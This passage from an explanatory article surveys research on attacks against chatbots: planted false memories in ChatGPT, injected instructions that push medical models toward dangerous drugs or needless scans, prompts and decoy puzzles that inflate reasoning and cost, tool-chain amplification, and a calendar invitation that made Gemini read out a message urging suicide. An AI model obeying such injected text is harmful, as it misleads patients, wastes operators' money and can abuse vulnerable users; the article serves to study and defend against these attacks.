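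The false memory has an advantage over the parcel note because it looks like the user's own wish. A chatbot is supposed to respect such wishes, so the training that ranks users above documents may help the attacker. However, the attack affects only one account, and the user can end it by deleting the memory in the settings or turning memory off. But many people would have no reason to look there, and would probably believe the message and wait for the maintenance to finish.

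Rehberger reported the false memories to OpenAI in May 2024. The company closed the report, classifying it as a model safety issue and not a security vulnerability. In June he sent OpenAI a demonstration in which a saved command secretly sent an attacker everything the user typed. OpenAI released a fix in September. According to Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*, the fix closed the channel used to send out the data, but websites and documents could still save memories.

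The fix therefore did not stop the maintenance message, which never had to send data anywhere. Rehberger objected that memories written by strangers damage the integrity of the user's account even if no data leaks. This seems right, since the maintenance attack denied a user the whole service without stealing any data.

Security companies have since found further ways to misuse ChatGPT's memory. Tenable's *HackedGPT* includes persistence among seven weaknesses and attack techniques. Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes an attack in which a shared file plants a memory that makes ChatGPT carry out the attacker's task before it answers any question. Both companies were concerned with data theft, but the same kind of task made Bing Chat time out, and storing it in memory would make the delay recur until the user found the memory. Neither company reports trying to cause such delays, and OpenAI may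 have changed the memory feature again since Rehberger's tests.

### Answers that look normal

Users who get a refusal or a maintenance message at least know to look for help elsewhere, but an answer that looks normal can lead them to do something pointless. The clearest measurements come from medicine, where researchers can check what a model recommends for each patient.

In *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) gave models summaries of 200 real hospital patients' notes and asked them to decide whether the patient should have a COVID-19 vaccine, suggest a drug, and list the tests needed for a diagnosis. They then repeated the tasks with an extra instruction in the prompt, which told the model to argue against the vaccine, to include two drugs that are dangerous together (ibuprofen and the blood thinner warfarin),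 or to add a list of scans to the tests it proposed.

The table gives the share of patients who received each recommendation, first without the extra instruction and then with it. PMC-Llama is a smaller model specialised in medicine.

| Recommendation | GPT-4o | GPT-4 | PMC-Llama 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine | 88% → 6% | 100% → 4% | 36% → 12% |
| Dangerous drug pair | 1% → 61% | under 1% → 81% | 3% → 11% |
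| Ultrasound | 43% → 94% | 21% → 80% | 8% → 13% |
| CT scan | 64% → 90% | 49% → 90% | 16% → 32% |
| X-ray | 60% → 90% | 32% → 63% | 15% → 23% |
| MRI scan | 30% → 94% | 25% → 89% | 7% → 17% |

The best example of an attack that wastes effort is an inserted instruction that made GPT-4o recommend more MRI scans. GPT-4o recommended a scan for fewer than a third of the patients without the instruction, and for nearly all of them with it. Most of these scans would not injure anyone, but they would take up patients' time and hospital appointments that other people need. The researchers also found recommendations that could be harmful, including MRI scans for unconscious patients with pacemakers and ibuprofen for patients with kidney disease.

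Yang and colleagues found that PMC-Llama changed least because it was poor at understanding instructions of any kind. Newer models were no safer, and Llama 3.3 70B was more susceptible overall than the Llama 2 models. With the extra instruction, it recommended the dangerous drug pair for 86 per cent of patients, up from 3 per cent.

These rates are high, but the attacker in this study had an unusually strong position. The extra instruction was in the prompt that a service adds to its users' questions, which is where the operator's instructions normally go. The study therefore shows what a dishonest or hacked operator could do. An outsider who can only plant a document would probably succeed less often.

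The manipulated answers were hard to recognise because they included reasons. An answer arguing against vaccination would explain how the vaccine might worsen the patient's particular illness. When Yang and colleagues asked GPT-4 to tell normal answers from manipulated ones, its accuracy was below 1 per cent. Guessing would be right about half the time, so the figure probably means that GPT-4 identified almost none of the manipulated answers, not that it misjudged nearly every answer.

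### Newer models and newer tests

No published study seems to have repeated the unnecessary-scan experiment on models released in 2026. The closest test on more recent models is by Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*. They simulated conversations between patients and three inexpensive commercial models, and secretly added text to the patients' messages. In 102 of 108 conversations, the model recommended the unsuitable treatment that the attacker wanted, and in 75 it was still recommending that treatment two turns later.

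Many of the scenarios involved dangerous drugs, but in some the advice was closer to useless. In five of the twelve, the added text promoted red ginseng, for instance to patients with diabetes or high blood pressure, who might then put off proper treatment. The attack worked in all 45 conversations, and the advice persisted in 41. Ginseng's harmless reputation may have helped, because there is less reason to refuse to recommend a herbal remedy than an opioid.

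In October 2025 Lee and colleagues also tested an extreme case: whether inserted text could make three of the strongest models then available recommend thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, to a pregnant woman with nausea. They assumed that malicious code in the patient's browser added the text, so it reached the models as if she had written it. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended the drug in all five attempts, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet did in four out of five. None recommended it without the added text. Fifteen conversations about one drug can't establish a general rate, but they show that strong models could still fail badly.

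Documents can mislead medical models without containing a command. *When Agentic LLMs Trust Poisoned Tools* (2026) reports 10,500 trials in which models had to choose between an authentic clinical guideline and an altered one. They chose the altered guideline 41 per cent of the time. The rate was 44 per cent when the alteration inserted a command and 62 per cent when it removed a drug warning. Models that reason before answering chose correctly in 71 per cent of trials, compared with 57 per cent for the others. Resisting every inserted command would not have prevented the most common failure, because a missing warning leaves nothing suspicious for a model to notice.

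Reasoning does not always help, however. *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support* (2026) describes tests on models that interpret images from operations and examinations. Inserted text and pictures led some models to overlook polyps, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. When the researchers asked models under attack to reason step by step, one OpenAI model's accuracy fell from 50 to 37 per cent, while that of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-VL rose from 42 to 67 per cent.

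How often a model obeys an inserted command is also a poor guide to how much harm results. Lee, Jang and Choi (2026), in *MPIB*, rated the answers of 13 freely available models for harm on a scale from 0 to 4, counting an attack as successful from level 2 and as seriously harmful from level 3. Commands in retrieved documents produced a larger share of failures at exactly level 2 than commands in the user's own message. A test that counts only serious harm would miss these answers, although a patient who relied on one could still lose time or get the wrong advice.

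The most recent of these studies produced the answer closest to being empty. Hauke, Clusmann and colleagues (2026), in *What the model knows but does not say*, asked the model Gemma 3 to summarise hospital discharge letters. In some letters they had hidden a false style guide that called for a reassuring tone. In one example, the summary of the altered letter said, in effect, that all was well, while the summary of the unaltered letter named a kidney cancer and the patient's other illnesses.

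A second language model checked the summaries for manipulation and flagged only 2 of the 50 from letters with the false style guide. Two physicians assessed a sample of the study's answers and also flagged almost none of those with missing diagnoses. But a tool that translated Gemma's internal activity into words revealed the manipulation in 49 of the 50 cases, so the command left clear traces inside the model that did not show in its answer.

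The checking model was not given the original letters. A doctor who compared the summary with the letter would notice that it left out the cancer. But people ask for a summary to avoid reading the letter, and a patient who trusted this one might not make the next appointment.

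## How can a short text make a chatbot slow and expensive?

Some attacks make a chatbot do far more work than the question needs, whereas writing a misleading summary takes about as much work as writing a good one. The answer may still be correct, but it arrives late, costs the operator more, and can delay other people's requests on the same computers.

A language model first reads the whole input, which is fast because the hardware can work on all the tokens at once. It then writes the reply, which is slower because it has to repeat all its calculations for each token. The cost of a reply therefore grows roughly in proportion to its length, as Li, Wang and colleagues explain in *ThinkTrap* (2025). The model also keeps intermediate results for every token it has read or written. These take up memory on the graphics processor (GPU), the chip that does the calculations, until the model stops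 writing.

Suppose the parcel company's chatbot normally needs 50 tokens to tell a customer where her parcel is. If something in the context window makes it write 5,000 instead, it occupies the hardware for about a hundred times as long. The amplification factor is the number of tokens, time or cost under attack divided by the same quantity for a normal request. In this example, it is 100 for tokens. A high factor can mean that the attack produced a lot of text or that the normal reply was very short, so it helps to know both numbers.

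Who pays for the extra tokens depends on the contract. An operator that rents a model usually pays the provider for every token, including reasoning that the user never sees. *OverThink* (Kumar, Roh et al., 2025) gives the price of GPT-5.5 Pro, one of the most expensive models, as $270 per million output tokens, so 50 tokens cost just over a cent and 5,000 cost $1.35. A parcel company would probably choose a much cheaper model, but 5,000 tokens would still cost 100 times as much as 50. Subscribers to a service such as ChatGPT pay a fixed monthly fee, so the provider bears the extra cost.

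Attacks of this kind are older than today's chatbots. In 2021 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues described sponge examples, inputs that make a neural network use as much time and energy as possible. A genetic algorithm can find them by trying many inputs, keeping those that use the most time and energy, and combining and altering these to produce the next batch. When Li and colleagues tried a genetic search on Llama 3.2, a small model from Meta, it drew longer replies than their own newer method as long as the search was very limited. The claim in *Chatter Attack* (Miao, Cao and colleagues, 2026) that sponge examples suit translation systems and don't carry over directly to current language models therefore seems too strong.

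### Delaying the end of the reply

An attacker can lengthen a reply by making the model less likely to produce the end-of-sequence token, which ends the reply. If the chance of stopping were the same at every step, cutting it from 1 in 50 to 1 in 5,000 would raise the average length from 50 tokens to 5,000. In a real reply, the chance rises when a sentence seems complete, so attackers look for text that keeps the reply from seeming complete.

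The web page that told AI systems to print a word five million times was a crude attempt at this. Researchers use automated searches to find less obvious texts. Engorgio, a method from 2025, uses a model's internal calculations to find prompts that suppress the end-of-sequence token, and it works badly without access to those calculations. *ReasoningBomb* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested it on ten models that the researchers could only query from outside. Replies averaged between 282 and 731 tokens, depending on the version, compared with 1,158 for simple factual questions.

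In *Prompt-Induced Over-Generation as Denial-of-Service* (2025), Manu, Guo and colleagues built a benchmark, or standard test, for attackers who know how a model divides text into tokens but can otherwise only send it text and read its output. The first of two methods is a genetic search over openings of three to seven tokens, all English words. An opening gains one point for each token of output, but loses two for each token of its own length and five for each token by which the output falls short of the limit. The second method trains a small neural network to write openings that should produce output of a chosen length.

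The main results are for Phi-3, a small Microsoft model that anyone can download. Manu and colleagues compared the output with the size of the context window instead of with a normal reply, so their figures are not amplification factors. Output averaged 1.4 times the window with the first method and 2.7 times with the second. In 46 per cent of trials with the second method, the model was still writing when it reached the limit. The tests gave the model only a short opening to continue, without an operator's instructions or a user's question, so it had little to indicate when the text was finished. The same openings might have much less effect when attached to a user's question about a parcel.

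Li and colleagues assume the attacker is an ordinary customer of a commercial service, who sees only the replies and has limited money for trying out prompts. Searching through every possible 20-token prompt would take far too long, so their method, ThinkTrap, represents each prompt with 20 numbers, varies them, turns them back into words and keeps the changes that lengthen the reply.

The researchers tried the method on eight models, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 3.2. For four of them, a search that used 10,000 tokens was enough to find a prompt that drew a reply of 4,096 tokens, the most the researchers allowed. The others needed up to 100,000 tokens. At June 2025 prices, the search on Gemini cost about ten cents.

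ThinkTrap's target of 4,096 tokens would be absurdly long for a reply to a parcel query, but it is ordinary for a model that reasons before answering. Liu and colleagues found that DeepSeek R1 wrote about 18,000 tokens on average to solve a problem from a school mathematics competition. Pasting in a hard problem could therefore keep such a model busier than a prompt that only meets ThinkTrap's target, although some of ThinkTrap's prompts might have drawn much longer replies without the limit on length.

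### Provoking long reasoning

Many models now write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and services often hide it from the user. Its length varies with the question. An attacker can lengthen it by giving the model a hard problem or by making it keep rechecking its conclusions.

Miao and colleagues' method, Chatter Attack, uses doubt to prolong a model's reasoning. It searches for a 20-token prefix that is gibberish to a human reader but, when placed before a question, makes the model begin its reasoning with a short phrase about some complication. They aimed for a short phrase because a long one is much harder to produce reliably, since one unexpected token can change the rest of the reply. The search also favours prefixes that keep the later reasoning tied to that phrase, especially after words such as "wait" and "however", and that keep the model uncertain about each next token.

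The main version of the attack needs access to the model's internals, which outsiders have only for models they can download. Tests covered three of these: a small version of DeepSeek R1, Alibaba's QwQ-32B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. On school arithmetic problems, the DeepSeek model's average reply grew from 424 to 13,346 tokens, or 31.5 times as long, and the average time rose from about 5 to 105 seconds. Replies became about 8 times as long for gpt-oss-20b and 3 times as long for QwQ-32B.

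Many of the long replies were also useless. On harder mathematics problems, the DeepSeek model's accuracy fell from 92.5 to 16.4 per cent, mainly because it often reached the limit of 16,384 tokens before answering, by which time a user would have waited more than a minute.

Liu and colleagues used hard questions instead. They imagine an attacker who subscribes to a chatbot for a fixed fee, perhaps under several accounts, and sends it short puzzles in ordinary language, such as ones with nested conditions or contradictory constraints. The researchers trained a language model to write these puzzles by rewarding it for ones that should keep another model reasoning for longer.

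Training like this tends to slow down as the puzzles improve, because better ones take longer to test. In one comparison, the time to get a full reply rose from 23 to 191 seconds. The researchers avoided the wait by training a small program to predict the reply's length from the other model's internal activity just after that model had read the puzzle. Each prediction took about 0.2 milliseconds, and the predictions correctly identified the better of two puzzles about 70 per cent of the time.

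They then sent the puzzles to ten models, three of them commercial. The table gives the average number of tokens each commercial model wrote in response to the puzzles and, for comparison, to two kinds of harmless question.

| Model | Simple factual question | Competition mathematics problem | ReasoningBomb puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 | 401 | 9,591 | 24,701 |
| GPT-5 | 1,232 | 2,222 | 6,783 |
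| Gemini 3 | 781 | 11,534 | 21,646 |

The amplification factor is about 6 for GPT-5, 28 for Gemini 3 and 62 for Claude 4.5 when the attack is compared with a simple question, but only 2 to 3 when it is compared with a competition problem. A subscriber who submitted many ordinary mathematics problems could therefore do much of the same damage, so a provider can't easily tell an attacker from a keen student. Liu and colleagues also report a ratio of 286.7, which is the length of the reply divided by the length of the prompt. This shows how little the attacker has to type, but it doesn't measure how the load compares with normal use.

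### Decoy problems in retrieved pages

An attacker who sends these texts himself needs an account and may lose it. He can avoid this by putting them on a page that other people's chatbots retrieve. In Kumar and colleagues' OverThink attack, the page contains a decoy, a harmless problem unrelated to the user's question, and commands telling the chatbot to solve it and leave it out of the answer.

To choose their decoys, the researchers measured how many reasoning tokens models used on various problems. Sudoku puzzles took about 21,000 on average across three models, more than twice as many as problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, so a problem's difficulty for people is a poor guide to how much reasoning it triggers. Once the researchers had a promising type of problem, they used a language model to rewrite it over several rounds, keeping the versions that led to the longest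 reasoning.

The user still gets the right answer, which makes the attack hard to notice. She waits longer for it, and the operator pays for reasoning that neither of them may ever see. If the stranger's parcel note contained a decoy, every customer whose question retrieved the note would get the correct delivery status, but late.

Kumar and colleagues report that reasoning grew 13-fold on one set of factual questions and 46-fold on another. Decoys in pictures had a much weaker effect, lengthening reasoning at most 2.7-fold. The team also hid decoys in files that coding assistants read, such as instructions and program code, and these lengthened reasoning up to 17-fold.

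Other researchers who tried the method found that its effect varied widely between models. In tests by Liu and colleagues, GPT-5 wrote about 11,300 tokens when given a decoy, nine times as many as for a simple question, while DeepSeek R1 wrote only about a third more than usual. An attacker who doesn't know which model a chatbot uses therefore can't count on causing a long delay.

*CODE* (2026) applies the same idea to documents planted in the collection that a chatbot searches, and uses contradictions to prolong the chatbot's reasoning. These may be harder to spot than a Sudoku puzzle in the middle of a news article, because genuine documents also contradict each other.

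### Chains of tool calls

Services cap the length of a single reply, which limits all these attacks. But a chatbot with tools may write many times for one question, since it can follow each tool result with another request. If the cap is M tokens each time, an attack that lasts n rounds can use up to n × M tokens.

*Beyond Max Tokens* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which the attacker runs one of the chatbot's tools or has replaced it with a lookalike. The chatbot calls the tool for a legitimate reason. The tool's description and replies require the model to follow a series of numbered steps and write out a long list at each one. If the model abbreviates the list, the tool repeats the request. After the last step, the tool returns the real result, unchanged.

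This is busywork, like the background task that made Bing Chat time out, but here the user usually still gets a correct answer. In one of two sets of tasks, 96 per cent of attacks on Llama 3.3 70B lengthened the work and left the answer correct. Without an attack, the model completed 98 per cent of the tasks.

The table shows the average number of tokens per question in the other set of tasks.

| Model | Normal | Under attack | Amplification factor |
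|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 87 | 57,255 | 658 |
| Llama-DeepSeek 70B | 157 | 68,464 | 436 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 195 | 77,052 | 395 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 389 | 67,656 | 174 |
| Seed 32B | 950 | 90,298 | 95 |
| Qwen3 32B | 770 | 67,585 | 88 |

Mistral Large has the highest factor, 658, even though it wrote the fewest tokens under attack, because its normal replies are very short. The totals under attack vary much less than the factors, from about 57,000 to 90,000 tokens, and give a better idea of the load an operator should expect.

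Zhou and colleagues ran these tests in a simulator, with prepared tool results and tasks that needed only one tool, so a real product might behave differently. *Clawdrain* (2026) describes a similar attack on agents (models that use tools to carry out tasks) running on a program called OpenClaw.

The stranger with the parcel note could not use this method, because the parcel company runs its own lookup. The risk comes from tools that somebody else supplies. If the company added an outside service for traffic reports, that supplier could lengthen every conversation in which the chatbot checked the traffic, making the company's bill much larger even though the answers were still correct.

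### Waiting behind a hostile request

A command that a customer types into their own chat usually harms only that chat. Over-generation is an exception because requests from different people share the same hardware, so a customer who keeps a server busy can delay responses to other users.

Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, gives a rough idea of the delay. Take one server that handles requests one at a time, in the order they arrive, with arrivals at random moments. The average wait before the server starts on a request is

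W = λE[S²] / (2(1 − ρ)), where ρ = λE[S].

Here λ is the average number of requests arriving per second, S is the time one request takes, E[ ] denotes the average, and ρ is the share of time the server is busy. Because the formula averages the squares of the service times, a few very long requests have a disproportionately large effect on the result.

Suppose six requests arrive each minute, so that λ is 0.1 per second, and each takes 2 seconds. The server is busy for a fifth of the time (ρ = 0.2), and the average wait is 0.1 × 4 / (2 × 0.8) = 0.25 seconds. If a tenth of the requests take 60 seconds instead, the average service time rises to 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 60 = 7.8 seconds, so ρ rises to 0.78. The average of the squared service times rises from 4 to 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 3,600 = 363.6. The average wait becomes 0.1 × 363.6 / (2 × 0.22), or about 83 seconds.

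The number of requests has not changed, and the server is still idle more than a fifth of the time. Yet a customer whose answer takes 2 seconds waits well over a minute for it to begin. If the share of hostile requests rises to about 14 per cent, work arrives faster than the server can finish it, and the queue grows until the attack ends.

Liu and colleagues simulated a server that worked in this way, handling one request at a time on eight GPUs. They mixed their puzzles with simple factual questions and allowed replies of up to about 32,000 tokens. When a tenth of the requests were puzzles, these took up 64 per cent of the computing time, and the server completed only 4.3 legitimate requests per minute, down from 8.5. Even when puzzles made up 1 per cent of requests, they took up a fifth of the computing time.

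Real servers process requests in batches, computing the next token for many replies at each step, so a short reply can finish while a long one is still running. The long reply takes some of the computing power and memory, which slows the others a little. New requests queue only when the server runs out of room for them. The formula therefore overstates the wait on a server with spare capacity.

Miao and colleagues ran the small DeepSeek model on one GPU with vLLM, a widely used program that batches requests, and sent it about 20 requests a minute. When a tenth of the requests were hostile, the average number of requests in progress rose from 2.2 to 17.4. Replies used 17 per cent of the memory set aside for them, up from 0.1 per cent.

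Honest users would hardly have noticed the slowdown. The average delay before the first token rose from 22 to 40 milliseconds, and output fell from 79 to 60 tokens per second, so a 300-token answer would have taken about 5 seconds instead of 4. Miao and colleagues describe this as severely hindering the service, but their figures don't support that. They did find severe congestion when they raised the hostile share of traffic further, up to 100%.

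Weaker hardware becomes overloaded sooner. Li and colleagues ran a small model on four gaming GPUs of a type sold in 2018 and sent it ten ThinkTrap prompts a minute. Early in the test, each prompt took the server about four minutes to process, so new prompts arrived long before it had finished the earlier ones. After the 80th prompt, the memory was full and many requests failed or timed out.

Tool chains strain even good hardware. On a server with eight much more powerful GPUs, Zhou and colleagues ran 25 attacked conversations at a time alongside a separate, legitimate workload. The legitimate workload slowed to about half its normal speed, and in one case to 35 per cent of it. But this attack was much heavier than one hostile request in ten, because all 25 conversations were hostile.

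### From small open models to commercial services

None of these teams attacked a commercial service at full strength, since that could have harmed real customers. The *ThinkTrap* researchers sent commercial models only a limited number of trial prompts. They measured the fall in throughput to 1 per cent of normal on private servers, though the abstract is easy to misread because it mentions the fall after tests on commercial services.

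Those trials, and similar ones by other teams, still show that a text that lengthens one model's replies often has only a weak effect on another's. Li and colleagues tuned prompts on a small Llama model that had extra training on material from DeepSeek R1, then tried them on other models. Other Llama models answered with fewer than 800 tokens, as did most unrelated models. But models with the same extra training, including some with a quite different design, often wrote at length. The weakness seems to come from the shared training material. If so, an attacker could prepare prompts on a small free model and use them on a larger one with the same training.

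The prefixes from Chatter Attack also lost most of their effect on models they weren't tuned on. Those tuned on the small DeepSeek model made the full DeepSeek R1 write only 1.2 to 1.4 times as much as usual. Prefixes tuned on gpt-oss-20b worked better on OpenAI's commercial model o3, which wrote 1.9 to 2.7 times as much as usual.

Tuning the attack against the target itself works better. Miao and colleagues tested a second version of their attack, which doesn't need a model's internals, on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a very large recent model, through its commercial service. On school arithmetic, the average reply grew from 240 to 2,860 tokens, a factor of 12. On three sets of harder tasks, the factor was about 3, partly because normal replies were already long. However, this version still seems to need the probabilities the model gives to particular words, and according to Li and colleagues, popular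 commercial services usually don't reveal these.

The strongest evidence that commercial models are vulnerable comes from the ReasoningBomb puzzles, which Liu and colleagues prepared on open models and then sent to Claude, GPT-5 and Gemini. A puzzle that is hard for one reasoning model is often hard for another, so the puzzles, unlike gibberish, don't depend on a single model's quirks. The developers of all three have since released newer models, which may use more or fewer reasoning tokens on the same puzzles. Kumar and colleagues found that newer generations of reasoning models used up to 2.3 times as many reasoning tokens, at much higher prices per token.

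A long reply from a commercial model does not necessarily slow the service for other users. In the server tests, the harm depended on the share of traffic that was hostile, and even 1 per cent had a measurable effect. At a small company that runs its own chatbot server, an attacker could supply a tenth of the traffic with a few requests an hour. On a service with hundreds of millions of users, the attacker would need an enormous number of accounts to reach that share, and the extra load from a handful of accounts would be too small to distinguish from ordinary variations in demand.

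A small operator that rents a commercial model has little reason to worry about queues, because the provider has plenty of hardware, but it can run out of budget. An allowance that covers 10,000 ordinary replies covers only 500 if each costs twenty times as much. Some of the broken website chatbots that Kaya and colleagues found had used up their allowance, apparently without any attack. An attacker could use up the allowance on purpose, and the chatbot would then stop answering customers until the owner paid for more.

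## What do such attacks do to the people using the chatbot?

When an attacker uses up a chatbot's allowance, the operator's bill shows the financial cost but not the effect on customers who got no answer. Some of them phone instead. Others may feel distress, which here means a negative feeling such as frustration, anxiety or fear that results from the chatbot's behaviour.

An inserted command can distress users by making the chatbot respond slowly, refuse a request or give an irrelevant answer. It can also make the chatbot say something cruel or frightening. Most of the evidence on failed service comes from studies of how people interact with chatbots, and it involves ordinary faults, not attacks. The evidence on cruel messages comes mainly from security researchers, who have shown that attackers can produce them but have not asked users how they feel when they receive them.

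### Refusals and unhelpful answers

In *From Lived Experience to Insight*, Chandra, Naik and colleagues (2024) asked 283 people about times when a chatbot had harmed them psychologically, and analysed 290 incidents, most involving ChatGPT. The paper lists 19 harmful chatbot behaviours and 21 psychological effects.

One of the 19 behaviours is denial of service. In computer security, this term means making a service unavailable to its users. Chandra and colleagues use it for a chatbot that refuses or fails to answer, or doesn't acknowledge the user's problem, often without giving a reason. Their definition would include the parcel chatbot's false apology.

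Effects linked to such refusals include worse anxiety, lost trust and disappointed expectations. One participant asked for ways to reduce anxiety, and the chatbot declined and recommended seeing a doctor. This made the participant more anxious, because the chatbot neither fully explained its refusal nor acknowledged the problem. Some people took a break from chatbots after a refusal or a discouraging reply.

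If that case is typical, an unexplained refusal may upset people more than the parcel chatbot's apology, which at least gives a reason, though a false one. But the apology could waste more of their time, since a customer who believes it may wait for the lookup to start working again.

People can also take a refusal personally. One participant asked a chatbot about the past treatment of enslaved Black women, and it flagged the question as abuse of the platform. The participant concluded that the AI considered these women less deserving of attention. An attacker who deliberately triggers a safety filter could make a chatbot show users the same kind of message.

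Irrelevant answers can be upsetting too. A participant who asked about the symptoms and causes of genetic diseases got distressing stories and pictures of patients instead.

About half of the 290 incidents interfered with the person's daily activities, and in more than a quarter the effects lasted a few weeks. These figures combine all 19 behaviours, including a case where a chatbot gave potentially harmful diet plans to someone with an eating disorder, so they are weak evidence about the effects of refusals alone.

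The survey by Chandra and colleagues also cannot show how common such harm is, because it recruited only people who had already suffered a negative psychological effect from using a chatbot and had lived with mental health problems. Someone who was not bothered by a refusal would not have qualified. The answers do describe what the harm is like for those who experience it.

App reviews come from a broader group of users. Ahmed, Aziz and colleagues (2022) collected 205,581 reviews of 11 apps for *Thematic Analysis on User Reviews for Depression and Anxiety Chatbot Apps*. After they removed simple praise and other unusable reviews, only 9 per cent of the rest gave three stars or fewer. The complaints were mainly about usability, updates, privacy and uncreative conversation. These results offer limited reassurance because the researchers chose only apps rated above four stars, and a person who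 abandons an app in distress may never review it.

### Waiting for a reply

An experiment avoids these selection problems because the researcher decides who gets the slow service. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) had 240 people in the United States do short writing and advice tasks with a chatbot. Depending on the group, the chatbot waited 2, 9 or 20 seconds before the first word of each reply, and the rest of the text then appeared at the same speed for everyone.

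Participants then rated their frustration from 0 to 100. The group averages were between 10 and 17, and the length of the delay made no significant difference. People who waited 9 or 20 seconds rated the replies as more thoughtful than people who waited 2 seconds did, by about a third of a point on a seven-point scale, although the same model wrote all the replies. This effect was small, and delay accounted for roughly 4 per cent of the variation in these ratings.

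Of the 140 participants who noticed a delay, 45 per cent thought it made little or no difference, and 31 per cent took it as a sign that the AI was thinking. Another 7 per cent described the delays as frustrating, anxiety-inducing or disruptive, and such comments were more common with longer waits. About 14 per cent suspected a technical fault, and one wondered whether the internet connection had failed.

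An attack that prolongs a model's hidden reasoning also delays the first word of its reply, so some of the affected users might believe the chatbot is thinking carefully.

Tan and colleagues point out that their participants had nothing at stake and may have been more patient than people at work. A customer waiting for medicine might be much less patient. Each participant also faced the same delay throughout, whereas an attack can suddenly slow a chatbot that used to answer at once. The experiment was large enough to detect a medium-sized effect but could easily have missed a slight rise in frustration.

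People seem to tolerate delays less well in spoken conversation. In *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents*, Maslych, Hmaiti and colleagues (2025) had people talk to nine virtual reality characters, who replied after 1.5, 4 or 6.5 seconds. Longer delays made participants less engaged and more uncomfortable, and participants found delays beyond 4 seconds harder to bear. Having the character make a thinking gesture and say something like "hmm" helped somewhat, but a loading icon with a sound made no significant difference.

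One reason for the contrast may be that people usually answer each other within a second when they talk, so a pause of several seconds seems strange. The design may also have mattered, because each participant experienced all three delays and could compare them, while those in the text experiment experienced only one. The measure of discomfort was a single question about whether people had felt "awkward, scared, and strange", so a high score doesn't necessarily mean that anyone was afraid.

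Maslych and colleagues also review earlier research in which people had more to lose by waiting. People became more frustrated and angry when robots responded slowly during a shared task. In text chats between humans, people under time pressure reported frustration even when they could see the other person typing. These situations are closer to what a customer with an urgent problem faces.

Users cannot tell from a single long wait that something is wrong. *Facilitating the Integration of LLMs Into Online Experiments With Simple Chat* (2025) reports tests of Simple Chat, a program for putting chatbots into online experiments. When the program displayed text as it arrived, half of the replies began within about two seconds. But in the slowest set-up, even without an attack, one reply in twenty took more than 20 seconds to begin.

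### A support chatbot in South Africa

The people in these experiments did not need the chatbot's help, but those in *A qualitative study assessing the acceptability of a multi-agent AI Chatbot* (Humphries, Msimango and colleagues, 2026) might have. The 44 participants were men who have sex with men and transgender women, aged 18 to 29, who used a clinic in Pietermaritzburg for HIV treatment or prevention. All had symptoms of mild or moderate depression. They tried a chatbot that offered introductory counselling, and the researchers then interviewed ten of them and held four group discussions with the rest.

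Most participants liked the chatbot, especially its privacy and convenience. They complained about the kinds of failure that an attacker can cause. One person said it answered promptly at first, then more and more slowly, and finally not at all. Another was asked questions they had already answered. A third told it about a concern and kept getting the same messages, which did not address the concern.

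Nobody had attacked the system, and part of the slowness probably came from its design. Five copies of a language model, each with a different approach to counselling, processed every message, and a sixth combined their answers.

Humphries and colleagues found that these faults made the chatbot less acceptable, but they did not measure distress. The sessions lasted 20 to 30 minutes, and a staff member was present to help. Someone who encountered the same faults alone at night might have reacted more strongly.

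### Abuse from a calendar invitation

Attackers can also make a chatbot hostile to its user. Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, demonstrated this on Google's Gemini-based assistants. They attacked only their own accounts.

The attacker sends the victim a calendar invitation with a command in its title. The title imitates the markers that end a list of events and introduce new instructions. Nothing happens until the victim asks Gemini about upcoming meetings. Gemini then fetches the calendar, and the title enters its context window with the other events.

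In the test, the command replaced the assistant's usual introduction to the week's events with a message from the attacker, which Google Assistant read aloud. The message told the user that a medical test had found a disease, that the assistant and his family hated him, and that he should kill himself.

The false diagnosis might frighten even someone who could laugh off the insults. An assistant with access to a person's email could have read a doctor's letter, so the claim would not sound absurd.

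The attack works only if the invitation reaches the victim's calendar. Google Calendar can add invitations from everyone, only from known senders, or only after the user has responded. Limiting invitations to known senders offers little protection against a former friend or partner, who would also know what was likely to hurt the victim.

Nassi and colleagues reported the attacks to Google in February 2025, and Google asked for 90 days to deal with them. In a statement that June, Google called the techniques "theoretical", although the researchers had filmed them working on Google's released products. Google said it had added classifiers to detect injected commands, stricter handling of links, and more confirmations for sensitive actions.

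The confirmations help against other attacks in the same paper, such as one that opened the windows in the victim's home. They would do little against verbal abuse, because reading out a calendar is not a sensitive action. The abusive message also contained no link, so protection against it would depend mostly on the classifiers recognising the command.

The researchers rated the harm themselves, on a scale adapted from a cybersecurity standard for cars. They classed the abuse as moderate, the third of five levels, reasoning that offensive messages can significantly affect a user's mental health. They gave the same safety rating to switching on a boiler in the victim's home. They also considered the attack very likely, which makes the overall risk high on their scale. But their likelihood score mostly reflects how easy an attack is to carry out and doesn't measure how often anyone tries it.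 They also didn't base the harm rating on listeners' reactions.

The survey by Chandra and colleagues gives some idea of how people react to hostile replies. One participant called a chatbot's answer "borderline offensive" and said it made them feel worse about themselves and unsupported. Another reported that a chatbot had used demeaning language about their mental health condition and implied they were a "lost cause". As far as anyone knows, no attacker caused these replies, and they were much milder than the message in the calendar test.

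### Earlier ways to make chatbots abusive

Before chatbots could reliably follow commands, researchers looked for harmless questions that happened to draw toxic replies, meaning offensive replies involving hate or violence. Si, De Cristofaro and colleagues (2022), in *Why So Toxic?*, sent comments from 4chan, an internet forum known for abuse, to two publicly available chatbots. About 8 per cent of the replies were toxic. In up to 5 per cent of all exchanges, a non-toxic comment drew a toxic reply.

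They then built ToxicBuddy, a small language model trained to write more of these harmless-looking questions. In tests on three chatbots not used in its training, 3 to 8 per cent of its questions drew toxic replies. Some refinements raised this to 4 to 11 per cent. A safety filter reduced the rate to less than 4 per cent but also made the chatbots considerably less useful.

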